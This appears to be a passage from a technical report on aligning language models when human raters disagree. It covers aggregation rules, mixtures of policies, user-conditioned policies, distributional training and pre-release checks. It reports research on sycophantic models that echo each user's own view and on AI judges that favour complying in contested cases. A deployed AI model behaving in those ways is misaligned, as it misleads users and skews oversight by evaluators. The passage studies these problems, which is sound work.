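The rule also compares reward levels between groups, but comparisons within a group reveal only differences, so the developer has to choose where to set each group's zero. If each group's less preferred answer counts as 0, complying is worth 10 to the majority and 0 to the minority, while refusing is worth 0 to the majority and 1 to the minority. Without the KL penalty, the rule then makes the model comply 1/11 of the time instead of never, even though neither group's preferences have changed.

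**Drawing from a set of policies** is one of three uses that Halpern and colleagues propose for a calibrated set of reward functions. For each request, the system picks one function's policy at random, in proportion to the function's weight. The panel's requests would then be refused 30% of the time. This makes sense for stories or pictures, where Halpern and colleagues think variety is especially valuable. It is a poor fit when the dissenters believe an answer is dangerous, because a user who asks three times has a $1 - 0.3^3 \approx 97\%$ chance of getting it.

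A policy that adapts to the user can do better than any policy that treats everyone alike. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give the example of two equally common types of users who want different answers. Any single policy gives users the answer they want half the time on average, while a policy conditioned on each user's type can always give it to them.

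Their method takes a list of groups, which may overlap, and learns from one comparison per person. It looks for a policy that no fixed mixture of answers would beat by much in any group. The amount of data it needs grows slowly with the number of groups, but small groups need more. Brodkey and colleagues tested it by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-served group got about 93% of the utility that its best fixed mixture would have given it, compared with about 78% under Nash learning (average distortion of 1.08 and 1.28, respectively).

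Adapting to the user works well for coffee because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else, and it would similarly settle many disputes about length and format. But if the three dissenters want refusals because the answers could help someone hurt other people, refusing only the dissenters wouldn't prevent that harm. The method also can't help when the groups don't predict preferences, and demographic groups usually predict them poorly.

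Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, object that a system can reflect every view in the population while each user hears only their own. They want the model to point out when reasonable people disagree, and to change its position in response to reasons rather than pressure. Halpern and colleagues also worry about echo chambers, which they see as one reason to offer a few policies instead of one per person.

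**Presenting several views, or asking**, avoids choosing a side when the dispute is over a question the model can discuss. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) trained six small models on news and social media from the left, centre and right, and had a larger model summarize their comments. Human judges more often found that the resulting answers reflected a range of values, even compared with a model told to include diverse views. The judges weren't asked whether the answers were more useful.

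Asking the user a question works well when the prompt is ambiguous or the user might want either a short answer or a long one. For the panel's requests, the model can describe both positions on whether it should help, but it still has to provide or withhold the information. Asking about the user's purpose might help it decide, although users can lie.

### Matching a population's answers

Researchers have recently tried to train or adjust models so that their answers vary as much as people's do. They mostly use opinion surveys, where the real distribution of answers is known.

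Models often contain more information about this distribution than their own answers show. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) had three open models estimate what percentage of a group would choose each answer to a survey question. They then measured the probability that the models chose each answer when imitating a typical member of the group. The most likely answer differed between the two methods on 37% of questions. The models' own choices were also much too concentrated. Their average entropy, which is higher when answers are more evenly spread, was 0.17 to 0.51, compared with 0.77 for real people.

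The researchers combined the two distributions with a weighted average. Across six models, the average's top answer matched the model's own choice 95.6% of the time, up from 71.6% for the stated percentages alone. However, the distance from people's answers also rose, from 28.8% to 33.8%. To change how the model answers, a developer would have to draw answers from the average or train the model to match it.

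In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) train models to match a target distribution of answers. Their method scores each answer by whether the model produces that kind too often or too rarely. If the target is 70% complying and the model complies 90% of the time, the method rewards refusals until the mixture matches the target. Giving a whole group of answers one score based on its mixture wouldn't work with GRPO, a common training algorithm, because GRPO rewards an answer only for beating its group's average, and no answer can do that when all the scores are the same. The method substantially reduced the distance to targets that the model hadn't seen in training, with little loss of general ability.

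In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small, one-billion-parameter Llama model on the shares of Americans who chose each answer to political survey questions. On new questions, the average distance between the model's answers and people's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Making all of the original model's answers more random by the same amount reduced the distance only to 0.17.

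As a side effect, the model's accuracy fell on almost all of the general-knowledge topics that Jo reports. A second version, trained on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, became more accurate on those topics but worse at creative writing. It cut off about a third of its stories early and told jokes without punchlines. A larger model might do better, but these results give little reason to assume that a developer can adjust the spread of answers without changing anything else.

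Training for accuracy can also narrow the spread of a model's answers. After Ziaei tuned Tulu 3 on survey answers, it predicted individual respondents' answers more accurately than any other model tested (57.9%), but its predictions had only half the spread of the human answers, and only 11% for Nigeria. More random sampling barely helped, changing only 3.7% of the predictions at the highest setting tested.

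All of these tests measure opinions or short answers. A model that picks survey options in the right proportions might still comply with every contested request, so developers have to test compliance separately.

### Checks before release

The first check is to report results on contested comparisons separately. A reward model that picks the majority's choice on all forty of the panel's comparisons would match 92.5% of the 400 judgments. Splitting the result by comparison and by group reveals the problem that this high overall figure hides.

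| Judgments | Seven who prefer complying | Three who prefer refusing |
|---|---|---|
| All forty comparisons | 100% | 75% |
| Ten contested comparisons | 100% | 0% |

Pan, Yu and colleagues, in *FGD-Align* (2026), use separate tests of this kind. They measure accuracy on comparisons where raters largely agree. On those where raters disagree, they calculate

$$1 - \text{average of } |P - 0.5|,$$

where $P$ is the model's probability that the answer labelled as preferred is better. This rewards a model for being unsure, but not for being right about the split. On the panel's contested comparisons, a model that correctly predicts 70% scores 0.8, while one that wrongly predicts an even split scores a perfect 1. A completely certain model still gets 0.5. Comparing $P$ with the actual share of votes would be a better test.

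Developers should also check calibration within each group. A reward model with a gap of 0.85 predicts that any rater will prefer complying with probability 0.7. That is right for the panel as a whole, but 30 points too low for the seven who prefer complying and 70 points too high for the three who don't. A single score can't be right for both groups, so this check measures the error for each. It needs enough judgments from each group. With 100 independent judgments, the standard error of a group's share is up to 5 percentage points.

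The developer should test the policy as well as the reward model, because a weak KL penalty can turn a 70% prediction into near-certain compliance. This means having the policy answer each contested prompt many times, using the settings real users will get, and counting how often it complies. The right rate depends on the rule the developer chose. Refusing every time may be right for a policy meant to protect the worst-off group, but not for one meant to reflect the panel's split.

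AI judges are a poor way to assess the answers. Zhang and colleagues gave an AI judge pairs of answers from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and counted how often it picked a winner instead of calling a tie.

| Pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most raters called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging preferences | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Significant preferences for opposite answers | 76.0% | 65.0% |

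On MultiPref, the judge was as decisive about pairs on which raters disagreed as about pairs on which they agreed. This alone doesn't make it worse than a human judge, since each person on the example panel would also pick a winner every time. But ten people's choices would show the disagreement, while a single AI judge applies the same preference to every answer it scores.

That preference also tends to go in one direction. When MultiPref's raters disagreed about whether to comply or refuse, the judge chose the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. Between two refusals, it tended to choose those that suggested a solution and reject those that plainly said the model couldn't help. On ambiguous prompts, it gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations, and 6.94 to those that asked what the user meant.

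WildBench's judge preferred complying in every dispute over refusals among the prompts that Zhang and colleagues' reward model rated most divisive. A developer who relied on this judge would score a policy lower each time it sided with the three dissenters. Newer judges may behave differently, but developers can find out only by testing them on comparisons where the split among people is known.

Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from benchmarks of general ability. That makes those benchmarks fairer, but if developers delete the prompts altogether, nobody measures how the model handles disagreement. Developers should keep the prompts as a separate test, with human judges from each side who don't know which model wrote which answer. The judges should say which answer they prefer and whether they find each one acceptable. The developer should publish the results for each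 side separately, because if seven judges are satisfied and three object to every answer, an average would hide the objections.
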